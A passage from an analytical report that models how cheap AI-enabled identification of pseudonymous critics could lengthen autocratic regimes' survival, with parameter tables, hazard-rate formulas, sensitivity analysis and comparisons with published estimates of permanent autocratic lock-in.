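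Finally, v is the share of newly identifiable critics who escape the effect and remain active, for example by organising through a church or an encrypted group. It excludes people who go silent, because d already includes them. Writing less about oneself also helps, as the film experiment by Lermen and colleagues showed. No study has measured how many critics could protect themselves in these ways and still reach an audience. The best guess is 30%, with a range of 10% to 60%.

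| Input | Smallest effect | Best guess | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, critics newly identifiable | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| d, fall in their participation | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| e, response of success to participation | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| v, critics who evade | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| r, fall in the hazard from mass dissent | 0.01% | 1.9% | 52% |

The best guess is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.0189, or 1.9%. This is close to the 3% fall in mass protests estimated earlier, but that is only mildly reassuring because both figures use the same guess about how many protests depend on pseudonyms.

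The 52% estimate assumes that all four inputs are extreme at once. That is unlikely, but less unlikely than if the inputs were unrelated, because a country where most critics rely on pseudonyms is probably also one where many protests do. The earlier upper estimate for mass protests, 18%, is a more sensible high case.

The value of r can also be negative. If anger at being identified brought 10% more of these critics into the opposition, d would be −10% and r would be −0.9%. The corrected evidence from Poland rules out neither this increase nor a small deterrent effect.

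### From a weaker opposition to a longer-lived regime

A regime's chance of surviving T years is

S = exp(−hT), where h = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

The three hazards come from mass dissent (h₁), from elites (h₂) and from all other causes (h₃), such as lost wars. The exponential gives nearly the same answers as multiplying yearly survival chances, and makes it easier to see what each hazard contributes. Cheap unmasking multiplies h₁ by (1 − r) and does not change h₂ or h₃.

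The effect depends heavily on what else threatens the regime, so the table compares three worlds. The first uses the best guesses for autocracies since 2001, which are a 1.4% annual risk of falling to mass dissent and a 2.1% risk of falling to anything else. In the second, the ruler has used AI to remove most of the other threats but still needs the public to work and to serve in the police. In the third, he also no longer needs the public, and mass dissent barely threatens him. The risks in the second and third worlds are invented, since no such regime exists.

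| World | Hazard from mass dissent | Hazard from elites and other causes | 50-year survival without cheap unmasking | With r = 1.9% | With r = 18% | With r = 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average autocracy since 2001 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 17.4% | 17.6% | 19.7% | 25.0% |
| Other exits mostly closed | 1.4% | 0.4% | 40.7% | 41.2% | 46.1% | 58.5% |
| Dissent already powerless | 0.1% | 0.4% | 77.9% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 79.9% |

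The best guess is that, over 50 years, unmasking saves about one regime in 430 in the first world, one in 185 in the second and one in 1,400 in the third.

This pattern arises because unmasking multiplies the chance of survival by exp(r × h₁ × T), whatever the other hazards are. This factor is about 1.013 in the first two worlds. In the first, most regimes that escape an uprising fall to something else within the 50 years, so the 1.3% increase applies to a small chance of survival. In the second, regimes that escape an uprising usually last, so the same increase adds more. In the third, there are hardly any uprisings to prevent, so the factor is only 1.001.

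Unmasking therefore helps a ruler most when he has dealt with his other problems but still depends on his people. Even then, the other tools matter far more. Moving from the first world to the second adds 23 percentage points to a regime's chance of survival, about forty times the best guess for what unmasking adds in the second world.

### Which input matters most

The next table shows how many percentage points unmasking adds to an average autocracy's chance of surviving 50 years when one input changes and the others stay at their best guesses. The best guess is 0.23 points.

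| Input changed | Points added at one end of its range | Points added at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| e, from 0.05 to 1.8 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| q, from 5% to 80% | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| d, from 10% to 40% | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| v, from 60% to 10% | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Hazard from mass dissent, from 0.4% to 3% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Hazard from elites and other causes, from 2.1% to 0.4% | 0.23 | 0.54 |

The result varies most with how strongly success responds to participation. But that response combines a guess about how many protests depend on pseudonyms with a guess about how badly those protests suffer when people withdraw. Each guess has a sixfold range, so each alone is less uncertain than q, which has a sixteenfold range.

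Much of the range for q reflects real differences between countries. Someone who knows which platforms a country's critics use, and whether those platforms comply with demands from its police, could narrow it considerably. Narrowing the range for e would require a count of past uprisings that began with pseudonymous organisers, which nobody seems to have made.

Near the top of its range, a higher hazard from mass dissent has little effect on the gain over 50 years. Unmasking can prevent more uprisings, but fewer regimes survive that long. For small values of r, the gain peaks when mass dissent ends 2% of regimes a year.

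The software's accuracy isn't a separate input. It affects q, because a method that almost never worked would expose almost nobody, and d, because people fear a method more when they see others caught by it. But raising recall from 30% to 60% would not double r unless it also doubled the fear or the arrests.

### When the country starts as a democracy

The survival model begins with a regime already in power. Cheap unmasking could also help an elected leader turn a democracy into an autocracy, and this needs a separate factor. If B is the chance that a democracy becomes an autocracy, and unmasking raises it by a proportion g, the chance that the country ends up with an autocracy that then lasts T years is

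B × (1 + g) × S

The Forecasting Research Institute's recent survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives some idea of B. It reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026. China and Russia are the only two of the ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index classes as authoritarian. The median expert expected that number to stay roughly the same until 2040. But if AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

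The survey report doesn't give the chance for at least one country. If it is 50%, the expected number is about 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.8 countries, or an average chance of 10% for each of the eight. This estimate applies only if AI advances very rapidly. It already includes any effect the experts expected from surveillance, which those who predicted more backsliding gave as a reason.

There is no good evidence for the value of g. Setting it at 2% means assuming that unmasking weakens resistance to a would-be autocrat about as much as it weakens resistance to an established one. The effect could be larger, perhaps 10%, because there is more material to search in a democracy. It could also be zero if food prices decide the election.

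In the second world, where the other exits from autocracy are mostly closed, the chance that a leading democracy becomes an autocracy that lasts 50 years is 10% × 40.7%, or about 4.07%, without cheap unmasking. With cheap unmasking, the chance is 10.2% × 41.2%, or about 4.20%. The difference, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.14 percentage points.

In an established autocracy where registration already exposes nearly everyone, q is about 5% and r is 0.3%, so in the same world unmasking adds 0.09 points. By this estimate, unmasking adds more risk in a democracy with a 10% chance of turning autocratic than in an autocracy of this kind. The reverse would be true if the democracy's chance of turning autocratic were 5%.

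### Where the model is likely to be wrong

**The hazards are not independent.** *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) catalogues more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, from 1789 to 2016. It allows several causes for each ending because one can lead to another, as when a coup follows a revolt. The 1.4% for mass dissent already includes some coups and elections that depended on crowds. But officers who see no public anger may also be slower to start plotting. If so, unmasking would also lower the hazard from elites, and the model's estimate of its effect is too low.

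Unmasking could also lower some hazards and raise others, if a ruler who no longer hears criticism makes more mistakes. The best guess is that unmasking lowers the total hazard by less than 0.03 percentage points a year. A rise in the other hazards from 2.1% to 2.13% would cancel this, and that change is too small to detect with existing data.

**The rates are not constant.** Djuve and colleagues found that regimes tend to be most fragile when they are young. The overall rate also varies by era. About 20% of regimes broke down in 1848, compared with 1% to 5% a year between 1880 and the First World War. In a statistical analysis, they found two long periods of frequent breakdown, from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, each followed by a calmer one. The figures used here come almost entirely from the calm period that began in 1995, which may not last another 50 years.

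The value of r won't stay constant either. Lermen and colleagues expect future models to let almost any adversary carry out such attacks, which would raise q in countries whose police lack technical skill. But critics will learn new habits, and people who were frightened at first may return, as some Korean forum users did.

**The model's single average rate underestimates how many regimes last a long time,** and long-lived regimes are the ones that matter for lock-in. In a group made up equally of monarchies, which end at about 2% a year, and military regimes, which end at about 13%, the average rate is 7.5%. At that rate, the model would predict that only 2% of the group survives 50 years, but about 18% would, nearly all of them monarchies.

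Country-by-country forecasts would improve this estimate. The project *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* trains machine-learning models on more than 230 years of regime changes to estimate each country's risk, but its forecasts cover only the next three years. The estimate could also be adjusted for income. Djuve and colleagues found that popular uprisings bring down regimes much more often in poor countries, while the link between poverty and coups is weaker. Countries rich enough to build advanced AI may therefore face less risk from mass dissent than the 1.4% used here, in which case unmasking would prevent fewer regime breakdowns.

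**The result depends on what counts as the end of a regime.** Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the Shahs as one regime from 1925 to 1979. Djuve and colleagues split it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953. Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes in the years and countries both datasets cover, while Geddes and colleagues count 487 regimes and democratic periods, so a hazard rate based on Djuve and colleagues' data would be roughly twice as high.

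A citizen might care more about living under autocracy than about which regime is in power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, warn that researchers who count only transitions to democracy overestimate the survival of autocratic regimes by 100%. If half of all regime endings bring another autocracy, a country's yearly chance of leaving autocracy is 1.75% instead of 3.5%, and its chance of remaining autocratic for 50 years is 42% instead of 17%.

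### Comparison with published estimates of lock-in

The model can only estimate how much unmasking would raise the probability of lock-in, so the starting probability has to come from another source.

The most explicit published estimate, from 80,000 Hours, multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries to achieve it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is about 0.3%.

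Unmasking could raise this figure in two ways. It could help a regime survive until it has automated its army and economy. Over a 30-year transition at today's rates, the best guess for r raises the chance of survival by 0.8% in relative terms, and the high case of 18% raises it by 7.9%. Unmasking could also bring more of the leading countries under autocratic rule. If half of the lock-in risk comes from today's democracies, the best guess of 2% for g raises the total risk by 1%, and the high case of 10% raises it by 5%. Together, the two effects give a proportional increase of about 1.8% on the best guesses and 13% in the high case.

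| Source of the starting probability | Probability of lock-in | Added by unmasking, best guess | Added by unmasking, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, as Althaus cites it | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 230,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, current version | 1 in 330 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Caplan, over a thousand years | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 150 |

The first row comes from a forum post by David Althaus, a researcher who has written about risks from malevolent leaders. He cites the article's estimate as about 1 in 30,000 for a regime that controls the whole world indefinitely, which is roughly a hundredth of the article's present figure. Althaus thinks the risk is considerably higher than the estimate he cites, although he means a regime that controls only a significant part of humanity's future.

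Caplan's 1 in 20 estimate on Econlib covers a thousand years, so it fits a 30-year transition poorly. His conditional estimates, which 80,000 Hours reproduces, are more informative. He puts the probability at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall and 25% if only one country is left. Unmasking a country's own critics barely affects how many countries there are.

Experts also disagree about whether one country could gain a decisive lead over its rivals. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed members and partners of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in spring 2026. Of the respondents, 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens. Few chose a position near the middle. The survey didn't ask about permanent autocracy, and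 84% of those who gave their location were in North America.

The published starting probabilities differ by a factor of 1,500, partly because they describe different events, while the best guess and the high case for unmasking differ by a factor of about seven. Studying whether permanent rule is possible would therefore improve the estimate of the added risk of lock-in more than measuring how well language models identify people.
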